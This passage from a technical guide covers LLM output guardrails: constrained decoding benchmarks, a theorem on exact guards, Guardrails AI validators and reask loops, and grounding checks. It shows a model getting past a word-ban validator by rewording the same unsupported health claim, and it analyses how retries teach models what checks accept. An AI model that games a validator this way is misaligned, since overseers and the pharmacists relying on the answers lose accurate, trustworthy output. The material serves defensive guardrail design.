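If the software picks "high", the next token has to close the quotation marks, and then only the closing brace is left to write. The mask therefore changes with every token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an opening brace, which is valid at the start of a reply but not halfway through a field name.

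To work out the mask, OpenAI converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. Some other engines use finite-state machines, which can't track unlimited nesting. The pharmacy's schema has no nested fields, so either method would work.

In OpenAI's test with complicated schemas, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task matched the schema 93 percent of the time, and masking raised this to 100 percent. The output can still fail to match if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing the reply. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists both exceptions but otherwise tells developers that they don't need to validate the format. *Structured outputs*, from the smaller provider SubQ, recommends validating the parsed reply anyway.

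### How much of a schema the engines enforce

SubQ's advice is safer because constrained decoding is only as reliable as the engine that computes the masks. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects, and ran six engines on them. The table gives the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted and the model's output then complied with. The medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500.

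| Engine | Function calls | Medium schemas | Hard schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| Llamacpp | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 |

OpenAI's figures are low because its engine rejected 91 percent of the hard schemas, but every output for the rest complied. Outlines did worse than using no engine on the hard schemas, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. The open-source engines all ran with the same small Llama model and OpenAI's ran with its own, so comparisons between OpenAI's engine and the others are rough. Geng and colleagues also generated only one output per schema, so an engine that passed once could still allow an output that breaks the same schema.

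For a guardrail, it matters a great deal whether an engine fails by being too strict and blocking valid outputs, or too lax and allowing invalid ones. Geng and colleagues tested for both faults with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. Guidance was too lax in one category and XGrammar in 38. A lax engine may still produce valid output most of the time, but only because the model tends to follow the schema without enforcement.

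Providers also leave out parts of JSON Schema. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists `pattern` as unsupported, so the pharmacy chain would have to check the form of its citations after generation.

Masking need not slow the model down. For function calls, the model alone took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token. Outlines and Llamacpp roughly doubled that, and Outlines also needed about three and a half seconds to prepare each schema. Guidance cut the time per token to 6.4 milliseconds because it can fill in text without running the model when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field.

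These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since then. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for agents that can choose from dozens or hundreds of tools. Each tool has its own schema, and the set of tools may change between requests, so preparing everything in advance takes too long. The engine prepares most parts of a schema only when the model reaches them, and it reuses parts that several schemas share. It also lets the model write freely until it starts a tool call, then masks only the arguments of that call. From their own measurements, the developers report that the engine prepares schemas more than six times as fast as earlier ones and adds almost no delay overall. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now include it.

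### Whether format rules make answers worse

Since 2024, several research groups have reported that models reason less well when they must answer in JSON. Others attribute this result to how those groups ran their comparisons. Much of the disagreement goes away once the effect of requesting a format is separated from the effect of masking.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared ten models' free answers to maths, science and logic problems with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They only asked for the format in some runs and also masked invalid tokens in others, to separate the effect of the request from the effect of masking. The table gives average accuracy for free answers, in percent, and the change from it in percentage points.

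| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For Claude and Grok, masking was available only for JSON, so their last column covers one format instead of four.

In a direct comparison of the six open-weight models (those that anyone can download), asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 had one without masking. The newer commercial models' scores did not fall when the researchers only asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 59 points when the researchers used masking to enforce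 XML, although enforcing JSON did not lower it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no damage if everything else stays the same. They support this with a short proof. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Masking changes the probability of the correct answer to

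$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. If "high" were the right value in the pharmacy example, masking would have raised its probability from 0.40 to 0.50.

The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the schema, that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. The last assumption matters most in practice. Geng and colleagues describe a model that is about to write "89,000" where the schema permits only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then continue with "890000". A program that accepts only digits would have rejected "89,000" but accepts the wrong number. Both answers count as wrong under the proof's assumption, though a person would have understood "89,000". Lee and colleagues try to give credit for correct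 answers in a broken format and Nguyen and colleagues don't, which probably explains part of the difference between their results.

Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. The gains were largest, up to 17.4 percent, when the schema also contained information about the answer. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters, so the model could not leave one out. Geng and colleagues found small gains from masking. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 80.1 percent right without a masking engine and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with one.

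Neither side disputes that a model needs room to reason before it fills in the fields. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 51 percent of a set of hard maths problems in OpenAI's JSON mode, but only 10 percent when it had to answer through a function call, because it wrote the arguments without any reasoning. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format, or by switching on hidden reasoning. The pharmacy chain could do either, or put a reasoning field before the answer field.

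### Why format is the easy case

A program can tell whether any given reply fits the pharmacy's schema. It parses the text, counts the characters in the answer, compares the citation with the pattern and checks whether the confidence is one of three allowed words. Each step always finishes with a definite result. A rule is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether any given string satisfies it.

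Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that decidability is exactly what a perfect guardrail requires. In their model, a policy is a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The theorem holds for a generator that can produce any finite string:

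> An exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable.

One direction is simple. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on each output and block what is forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. To check whether a string $w$ is forbidden, we can run the generator on each combination of a prompt and a random seed in turn until it produces $w$. This search must end because the generator can produce any string. We then give the guard $w$ and the prompt that produced it, and the guard returns the right verdict because it is exact. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

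The second part of the theorem is that if the policy is undecidable, every guard gets infinitely many outputs wrong. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections to it would produce a guard that decides the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues present their results as consequences of older theorems by Turing, Gödel and Rice. These theorems imply that several natural policies are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can recognise all false statements of arithmetic, or tell from the text of every program whether it will ever take a certain harmful action. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable because a program can search the text for each phrase.

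No guard can read an arbitrary program and always tell whether it will e-mail someone outside the company. But a monitor that observes each action and can stop it only has to recognise such an e-mail when the program tries to send it. Amer and colleagues show that this monitor is exact for a specified list of harmful actions. This is a good reason to put the pharmacy's rule about recipients on the e-mail tool instead of on the code the agent writes.

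### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not measure how often a guard makes mistakes, since the guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no model will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that undecidability sets no minimum error rate. Some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 99.9 percent of what a model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set never lets a forbidden one through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. Nobody knows how to list such a set for a real model, so the argument doesn't help anyone build a guard. The minimum rate of wrongful blocks that Ray derived comes instead from the limited information available to a particular judge.

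Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they can't produce every finite string. Their possible outputs are finite in number, and a table with the correct verdict for each one would be an exact guard. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a perfect guard for a real chatbot is impossible. But the table would be too large to build, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different outputs of 1,000 tokens.

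A low average error rate may also understate the risk when someone is looking for the errors. If a share $\alpha$ of users are attackers, each obtains a forbidden output with probability $\sigma$, and each such output causes at least $\lambda$ damage, then the expected damage per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however well the guard handles everyone else.

The theorem applies only to a policy that divides all outputs into forbidden and permitted ones. It does not yet apply to the rule "do not overstate what the research shows", because the pharmacy's lawyers have not specified which outputs that rule forbids. A precise version of the rule may or may not be decidable, depending on how they define it.

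### The overstated draft fits the schema

Replies that match a schema often contain wrong values, even in simple copying tasks. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with the right one. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, matched the schema in 99.3 percent of cases, but only 79.8 percent of its values were correct. The best result of any model was 83.0 percent on ordinary text and 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the expected answer is "American". But some of the errors are real, such as a reply that calls someone an "American country music artist" when the source doesn't mention a nationality. The researchers' company also has a model in the test. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which looks at small models,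 describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema".

The pharmacy agent could now return its draft like this:

```json
{
  "answer": "This supplement makes adults sleep longer.",
  "citation": "P0417",
  "confidence": "high"
}
```

The reply passes every check because the answer is short enough, the citation is the number of the study that the search found, and "high" is a permitted value. It passes whether the software validates it afterwards or masks tokens during generation. The source and rating also make it look more trustworthy than the sentence alone did.

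The schema doesn't check the rating against the study. If the model wrote "low" instead of "high", with the same sentence in the answer field, the reply would still pass. The field is required and masking blocks every value except the three listed words, so the model has to write one of them even if it has no basis for choosing. SubQ's documentation warns that a required field needs a value even when the input doesn't supply one, and recommends defining a fallback. The chain could add "unknown" to the list, but the schema could not make the model choose it.

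## Output validators and reasking

An output validator is an ordinary function that receives an output, or one field of it, and returns pass or fail. So it can run checks that JSON Schema's fixed set of tests can't, such as looking up a paper in the pharmacy chain's database or estimating whether an answer is rude. Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library from a company of the same name, runs validators on a model's output and lets the developer choose what happens when one fails.

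### A Guard and its validators

The library's main object is the Guard, a wrapper around the call to the language model. Guardrails AI's *Guards* describes how the application sends its request through the Guard and gets back the model's raw output, the validated output and a flag called `validation_passed`. The developer can attach validators to the whole output, to a single field or to the incoming messages. The developer has to attach all the validators for one target in a single call, because a second call replaces the first set. For example, adding a check for personal data and then a check for insults in separate calls leaves only the check for insults.

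Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to stop its agent from presenting health effects as certain. In simplified Python, a validator for the answer field could look like this:

```python
SOFTER = {"makes": "may make", "proves": "suggests"}

class NoCertainEffect(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        found = [word for word in SOFTER if word in value]
        if not found:
            return PassResult()
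        fixed = value
        for word in found:
            fixed = fixed.replace(word, SOFTER[word])
        return FailResult(
            error_message=f"The answer contains {found}. Avoid these words.",
            fix_value=fixed,
        )
```

A `FailResult` holds an error message and, if the developer supplies one, a corrected value. For example, a validator might fail the draft "This supplement makes adults sleep longer" and return the corrected value "This supplement may make adults sleep longer."

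The error message needs to be written carefully because the model uses it to correct its output in a reask. The sample validator in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* has a small bug that deletes two swear words from the text before the message is built. If a model wrote "damn you!", the message would quote only " you!" as the offending text. The message also lists the banned words, so the model could probably still work out what to change.

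### Eight responses to a failure

For each validator, the developer sets what happens when a check fails, using the `on_fail` parameter. The table shows the result of each of the eight options for the JSON reply from the previous section, with the validator above applied to its `answer` field.

| Response | What happens to the pharmacy's reply |
|---|---|
| `reask` | The model receives the error message and writes a new reply |
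| `fix` | The answer becomes "This supplement may make adults sleep longer." |
| `fix_reask` | The library makes the same correction and checks it again; it would ask the model only if the corrected text failed |
| `filter` | The citation and the confidence rating go out without an answer |
| `refrain` | The application receives an empty result |
| `noop` | The draft goes out unchanged, and the log records the failure |
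| `exception` | The library raises an error, which the application has to handle |
| `custom` | A function written by the developer decides, for example by referring the question to the duty pharmacist |

The default `on_fail` action is `noop`, so a validator blocks nothing if the developer forgets to set `on_fail`. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* demonstrates this with a text that contains a name and an e-mail address. The personal-data check fails and `validation_passed` is false, but the text is returned unchanged. The application is protected only if its own code checks the flag.

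After a `fix`, the flag is true, even though the model's original output failed. In the same demonstration, the library replaces the name and the address with placeholders and reports that validation passed. That makes sense for personal data. For the pharmacy, however, the flag describes the sentence after the library has inserted "may". The library would also insert "may" into a sentence backed by twenty large trials.

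According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only `noop` and `exception` work when the reply streams to the user word by word. Although Guardrails AI made reasking popular, the same page recommends reasks and fixes for simple uses and exceptions for more complex ones, since an exception lets the application respond differently to each kind of failure. For the pharmacy, a failed check on a product answer might lead to a new search, while a failed check for personal data should probably end the task.

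### RAIL files, Pydantic classes and the Hub

Developers can define a Guard in several ways. An older one is a file written in RAIL ("Reliable AI markup Language"), a dialect of XML. Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* gives an example file for extracting bank fees from a document. One field holds the name of the fee, which should be in lower case and two words long. A name of the wrong length triggers a reask, while a capital letter only produces a log entry. The library also inserts the field descriptions into the prompt to tell the model what to produce.

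If a RAIL file names a type or check that the library doesn't support, the library treats the field as plain text and doesn't check it, so a misspelt validator could go unnoticed for months. Setting `strict="true"` on the output turns such mistakes into errors, and there seems to be little reason to run a safety check without it.

The newer way is to write a Python class with Pydantic, a library for describing data. Each field has a type, a description and a list of validators. According to the Python Package Index (PyPI) description of Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*, the Guard then gets the fields through function calling if the model supports it, and otherwise adds the schema to the prompt.

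Many developers used ready-made validators from the Hub, a catalogue run by the company, instead of writing their own. Guardrails AI (2024) announced the Hub in February 2024 as a place to find, build and share validators. Developers downloaded a validator with a command, and the company's servers could run the machine-learning models that some validators need.

Guardrails AI is closing the Hub's private registry and its hosted models. The company's *Migrating to 0.11.0* gives the final cutoff as August 6, 2026. AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile last checked in late August, gives it as August 25, so the company may have postponed it, but both dates have passed. Validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, where developers get most of their Python software, and installing them no longer requires a key from the company. RAIL files still work, but developers who used the hosted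 models have to run them locally or set up a server.

Validators also carry security risks because they are code that an application downloads and runs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes how versions of the library up to 0.6.7 ran a script named in the Hub's listing during installation, which could let malicious code run. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the library itself on PyPI, and security researchers found it within about two hours, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026). The migration guide doesn't connect the Hub's closure to either problem, and the move to PyPI doesn't protect against attacks like the second one.

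### What validators rely on

As with AgentSpec's predicates, how far a developer can trust a pass depends on how the function reaches its verdict.

| Basis of the verdict | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or length | A phone number must have a certain form | Passes a well-formed number that nobody owns |
| Lookup in outside data | The cited paper must be among the search results | Wrong when the data are incomplete or out of date |
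| Trained classifier | A score for toxic language must stay below a threshold | Misreads unusual or technical wording |
| Model judge | A model decides whether the sources support a sentence | Misreads the claim or the source |

`RegexMatch`, a validator from the Hub, belongs to the first kind. With a pattern for phone numbers, it accepts "123-456-7890" and rejects "1234-789-0000".

Even a check against a list can involve some judgement. The project's PyPI page shows a Guard that uses `CompetitorCheck` with the names Apple, Microsoft and Google. The Guard accepts "An apple a day keeps a doctor away" but flags a sentence about Apple releasing a new iPhone. A pharmacy would want a check to make the same distinction for products whose names are also everyday words.

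For a lookup, the validator needs data that change with each request. Guardrails AI's *Validators* explains that the application can pass such data with each call as "metadata". The pharmacy chain could pass the numbers of the papers the search just returned, and a short validator could then reject a citation of any other paper. This serves the same purpose as building a new schema for each question, and it works with models whose provider doesn't support constrained decoding.

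The toxic-language validator is an example of the third kind. The developer sets its threshold, 0.5 in the documentation, and can have it score each sentence separately. `ProvenanceLLM`, a grounding check, is an example of the fourth kind. It receives source texts as metadata and estimates whether they support the output.

### A reask, message by message

Suppose the chain attaches `NoCertainEffect` to the answer field with the response `reask` and allows two reasks. The pharmacist asks whether the supplement helps with sleep.

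The first request to the model contains the question, the text of the study and a description of the three fields. The model returns "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", with the citation P0417 and the confidence rating "high". The validator finds the word "makes" and returns a `FailResult`, so the draft doesn't reach the pharmacist.

The Guard now sends the model a second request with the validator's error message: the answer contains "makes", and the model should avoid this word. The model replies, "With this supplement, adults sleep longer." The validator finds neither of the two words it checks for and returns a `PassResult`. The Guard sets `validation_passed` to true and passes the reply to the application.

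The new sentence makes the same claim as the old one, but the loop worked as designed. The validator tests for two words, and the model removed the one it had used.

The documentation page *Use on_fail actions* shows a real case of this kind. GPT-4o-mini is asked to make up a person and an e-mail address, but the Guard rejects personal data. After one reask, the model returns a cheerful introduction followed by empty placeholders for the name and address. This output passes, although it lacks the fictional person the user asked for. The validator evidently treats invented names like real ones, so no useful answer could have passed.

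The Guard reasks only once unless the developer sets a higher limit. With a Pydantic class, the model rewrites the whole reply by default, including fields that had already passed, so a reask about the answer could also change the citation. The developer can restrict the rewrite to the fields that failed. This keeps the citation unchanged, but it also leaves the rating at "high" even if the new answer is far more cautious.

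The Guard may still return a result if the last permitted attempt fails. *Guards* warns that the validated output may be invalid when the flag is false. An application that ignores the flag may therefore pass on the draft the validator rejected.

### The arithmetic of retries

Reasking clearly raises the share of requests that end in a passing output. To estimate how many of those outputs are good, suppose that 80 percent of a model's drafts are good, and that the validator rejects 90 percent of bad drafts and 5 percent of good ones. For one attempt,

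$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78.$$

A request fails three times in a row with probability $0.22^3$, or about 1.1 percent, so 98.9 percent of requests pass within three attempts. Of the accepted answers, $0.02 / 0.78$, or 2.6 percent, are bad, compared with 20 percent without the validator. Each request takes only 1.27 model calls on average.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others, that a retry is as likely to be good as a first draft, and that the validator catches the same share of bad drafts each time. Reasking is designed to break all three assumptions, because the model receives the error message and changes its draft in response.

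Reasking is meant to produce a better second draft. But the model may also learn what the validator checks for, as it did with the word "makes". Suppose that 80 percent of retries are still good, but half of the bad ones now pass instead of a tenth. The pass rate for a retry rises to $0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86$, and $0.10 / 0.86$, or 11.6 percent, of the answers accepted on a retry are bad. Among all accepted answers, 4.5 percent are bad.

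Independence between attempts can also fail because some questions are harder than others. In the extreme case, the model answers four-fifths of the questions well and the rest badly, however often it tries. If the validator judges each draft afresh, every retry on a hard question gives the validator another chance to accept a bad answer.

| Assumption about retries | Requests accepted within three attempts | Bad answers among all accepted | Bad answers among those accepted on a retry |
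|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 98.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Half of bad retries pass | 99.6% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| A fifth of questions always get bad answers | 85.4% | 6.3% | 46.2% |

The second row has a higher acceptance rate than the first but worse answers. A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would mistake this for an improvement. In the third row, nearly half of the answers that needed a retry are bad, because most of the questions that fail the first time are the hard ones.

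Real systems probably lie somewhere between these cases, and a developer can find out where. Guardrails AI's *History and Logs* describes how the library logs the first check and each reask separately. The pharmacy chain could have someone read fifty answers that passed the first check and fifty that passed on a retry. If the second group were much worse, it would be better to send questions that need a retry to a person.

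### Experiments with retry loops

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of reasking. It added two commands to DSPy, a framework for building programs out of several model calls. Both commands check a condition and, if it fails, rerun the model call with the failed output and an error message in the prompt. If the retries run out, `Assert` stops the program, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues.

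The checks most clearly improved the output's format. A program that writes quiz questions produced well-formed JSON in 37.6 percent of cases without the checks and 98.8 percent with them. Constrained decoding now gets similar results without a retry, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

Another of their programs answers questions that take two searches. The researchers added two suggestions, that a search query should be under 100 characters and should differ from earlier queries. These improved the retrieval of relevant passages by 6.5 to 7.9 percent and the accuracy of the final answers by 3.4 to 14.4 percent. Code can check both conditions without evaluating the answer. The answers improved because a rejected query led to a different search, which retrieved text the model would not otherwise have had.

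Singhvi and colleagues also used the checks before deployment. They added failed drafts and their corrections to the prompt as examples, so that the model would make fewer mistakes on its first attempt. The share of tweets that met their standard for being engaging rose from 2 to 73 percent. This method reduces the need for retries, but it also teaches the model what the validator accepts, as in the second row of the table above.

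According to the abstract of "DSPy Assertions", programs with assertions satisfied the rules up to 164 percent more often and produced up to 37 percent more high-quality responses. Each figure is the best result for its measure, and the two may come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many passing outputs were poor. The gap does show why a test of retries needs another measure besides the pass rate.

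*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-calling agents in 580 scenarios from areas such as customer service, e-mail and finance. A run counts as correct only if the agent calls the right tools and gives the right answer. Before each tool call, three checks look for missing or wrong arguments, necessary tools that the agent has skipped, and irrelevant or redundant calls. If a check finds a problem, the agent receives feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id" and can try again up to twice. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

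Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 it had failed (19.9 percent) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed, raising its overall success rate from 74.0 to 78.8 percent. Across the six models tested, the gain ranged from 2.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped every model less than the checks did, and they hardly helped Opus at all.

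Chance can account for only a few of the 30 recoveries, unless the checks also prevented failures that chance would have caused. An agent can do better on a second run by luck, and Naik and colleagues don't report a second run without the checks. But luck should also make some scenarios that succeeded on the first run fail on the second, and only two did.

The false-positive rate of 0.5 percent counts only scenarios that ended badly, so it excludes cases where a check wrongly objected to a good call but the agent found another way to finish. In those cases, the pharmacist would still have waited for the extra calls. The paper describes its checks as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three. The same model generated the scenarios and scored the results. Its scores agreed with those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which supports the scoring in general, but the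 checks may still steer agents towards what this particular judge prefers.

Four in five failures remained with the checks in place. In nearly half of Opus's failures on the framework used for this test, the agent had left out a necessary tool call. The checks run when the agent proposes a call, so they don't run if it goes straight to its answer. A check on the final answer would cover those cases.

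The study compares agents that have the checks with agents that don't, so its results don't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of blocking bad calls. The LeanGuard experiment separated the two effects, and four of the five models did better with the explanation. Together, the two studies provide fair support for telling an agent why a tool call failed.

### What a reask adds to the evidence

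Feedback on a tool call often leads the agent to new information. An agent told that it left out a customer number can look the number up, and one told that it repeated a search query can write a different one, which is how DSPy's accuracy improved.

A reask about the wording of an answer gives the model no new information except the error message. The pharmacy agent still has only one observational study of 40 adults, no matter how many reasks it gets. Reasks could make the sentence shorter, more polite or free of certain words, and each version would look a little more trustworthy because it had passed a check.

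The model can still improve the sentence without new evidence, because its first draft left out much of the information in the study. If the error message included the fact that the study only compared users with non-users, the model might write "In one study of 40 adults, people who took this supplement reported sleeping 20 minutes longer than people who didn't," which the evidence supports. But to produce that message, a validator must compare the draft with the study and find that the draft claims more than the study supports. `NoCertainEffect` can't do this because it receives only the answer.

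With the `custom` response, the chain's developer could instead write a function that runs a second search when an answer fails and asks the model again only if the search finds another study. If it finds none, the function could return the study's own summary in place of the model's sentence.

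## Grounding checks: is the answer supported by the source?

A grounding check compares an answer with a source text and estimates whether the source supports it. Unlike `NoCertainEffect`, it can compare the pharmacy agent's sentence with the study that sentence is based on. Nearly all of these checks use a model to judge support, and they differ mainly in how much support they require and whether they return a verdict or a score.

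### Entailment: one question, yes or no

The simplest grounding check tests whether the source entails the answer, meaning that the answer has to be true whenever the source is true. The pharmacy's study doesn't entail "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", because the findings could be accurate even if the supplement did nothing and its buyers went to bed earlier than other people.

NeMo Guardrails has had a grounding check since 2023. The fact-checking rail that Rebedea et al. describe gives a language model the source text as "evidence" and the bot's reply as "hypothesis". It prompts the model to use only the evidence and answer yes or no to whether the evidence entails the hypothesis. If the answer is no, the bot can withhold its reply and say that it doesn't know.

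The researchers tested the rail on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions with passages and answers. To create unsupported answers, they had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar-looking ones that the passage didn't support. Half of the test answers were supported, so guessing would score 50 percent. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo judged about 80 percent correctly. Text-davinci-003 was better at accepting supported answers, while gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported ones.

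If 50 of a bot's 1,000 answers were unsupported and the checker correctly judged 80 percent of both the supported and unsupported answers, it would catch 40 unsupported answers but also block 190 supported ones. A current model would very likely do better, but the test would still be limited because a model wrote its unsupported answers on request. These may differ from the overstatements a model produces when it tries to summarise a study correctly.

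### The same rail today

The prompt has hardly changed. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the current version, in which the library converts "yes" to 1.0 and "no" to 0.0, and the bot refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. The library uses numbers here only because some of its other fact-checking rails return real scores.

The rail doesn't run unless the developer switches it on for a particular message. In the pharmacy's Colang script, this takes one extra line:

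```text
define flow product evidence
  user ask about evidence for a product
  $study = execute search_papers
  $check_facts = True
  bot summarise the evidence
```

The developer also has to put the text of the study in the variable `$relevant_chunks`, from which the rail reads the evidence. The library fills this variable automatically only when it retrieves the documents itself.

Switching the check on per message avoids extra model calls on small talk, but some replies that need checking are missed. The pharmacist's request for a note to the branches fits none of the chain's flows, so no flow sets `$check_facts` and the rail doesn't check the note. The library also switches the variable off after each check, so a flow that produces two replies has to set it twice.

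If the judge is a model that reasons before it answers, it can reach its output limit, 1,024 tokens by default, before it gives a yes or no. The rail then returns 0.0 and the bot refuses. This is the safe choice, but users would see the bot withhold good answers for no apparent reason, so developers who use a reasoning model as the judge should probably raise the limit.

NVIDIA warns that the rail depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and suggests purpose-built checkers for models that don't follow it reliably. The library supports two. AlignScore is a small model that scores how consistent a text is with a source, and Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a language model trained to detect hallucinations. An older edition of NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* reports that, in NVIDIA's own tests, AlignScore took about 220 milliseconds as a separate service and 45 when loaded in memory,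 much less than a self-check. The developer has to host the model.

### Agreement between several answers

A fact-checking rail needs a source to check the answer against. For questions without one, NeMo Guardrails has a hallucination rail, adapted from a method called SelfCheckGPT, that tests whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. A fabricated fact will probably change from one answer to the next, so disagreement between answers suggests hallucination.

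The rail generates extra answers to the same question, two by default, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. It then joins the extra answers into one text and uses a model to check whether the original answer agrees with them. With the default settings, one reply takes four model calls instead of one. If the answers disagree, the bot can withhold the reply or add a warning that it may be wrong.

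Rebedea et al. tested this rail on 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. They counted any reply as a failure unless the model recognised that the question had no answer. The older text-davinci-003 couldn't do this on its own, and the rail intercepted 70 percent of the questions, or 14 of 20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share handled properly rose from 65 to 95 percent, or from 13 questions to 19. (The paper's appendix gives the gain as 25 percent, which doesn't match these figures.)

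The test is so small that a single question changes the score by five percentage points. It also contains no ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate. False positives are likely for questions with several good answers. If a pharmacist asks for an example of a sleep supplement, the model might name a different correct product in each of three samples, and the rail could treat this as a hallucination.

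The opposite error matters more for the supplement. Suppose the model writes an overstatement with probability $q$ each time it answers the question, and its answers are independent. If the first answer is an overstatement, the probability that both extra answers repeat it is $q^2$. The overstatement then gets past the rail 9 percent of the time if $q = 0.3$ and 81 percent of the time if $q = 0.9$. A model may well turn "users slept longer" into "makes adults sleep longer" every time. All three answers would then agree on a claim the study doesn't support, and the rail would pass it because it compares the answers with each other and not with the study.

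### Scores and thresholds

Most commercial grounding checks return a score between 0 and 1 and let the developer set the lowest score that passes. Amazon Web Services' *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes the check in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. The check takes a source, a question and a response, and returns two scores. The grounding score estimates whether the response follows from the source, and the relevance score estimates whether it answers the question. If a developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, Bedrock blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either.

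In one of AWS's examples, the source is a bank's list of charges, which includes 23.99 percent for late credit-card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge for a credit card, and the bot replies that it is 23.99 percent. A check that only searched the source for that number would pass the reply, but the number belongs to a different charge, so AWS classes the reply as relevant but ungrounded.

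Other checks build the score from separate claims. Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)*, from a small software vendor, documents a guardrail that splits an answer into statements, judges each one against the source and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of statements the source supports}}{\text{number of statements in the answer}}.$$

Its example source gives the Eiffel Tower's location and the year it was built. If an answer states both and adds the tower's height, which is correct but not in the source, it scores two out of three, or about 0.67, and fails at a threshold of 0.8.

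A fraction like this has a serious weakness. True statements can make up for a false one, so a longer answer passes more easily than a short one with the same mistake. Suppose the pharmacy agent writes this note: "This supplement makes adults sleep longer. The evidence is a study of 40 adults. They reported their own sleep. The difference was 20 minutes." A checker that rejects only the first sentence gives the note 3 out of 4, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the note goes out, although the first sentence alone would have scored 0.

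Google's service also reports a fraction, a support score that Google Cloud's reference page *Method* defines as higher when the supplied facts support a larger share of the answer's claims. The service returns each claim with any citations for it, so the chain could write code that rejects an answer if a claim about health has no citation.

Developers can also attach labels to the facts they supply. The Chinese edition of Google's guide, *使用 RAG 检查接地情况*, gives the example of a fact about Toronto labelled "author: Wikipedia". An answer that attributes the fact to Wikipedia counts as grounded, but one that attributes it to the government of Ontario is less well grounded. The pharmacy chain could perhaps label its paper "observational study" so that the service gives a lower score to an answer that mentions a clinical trial. The label wouldn't affect the draft about the supplement, which names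 no source.

### Guardrails AI's provenance validators

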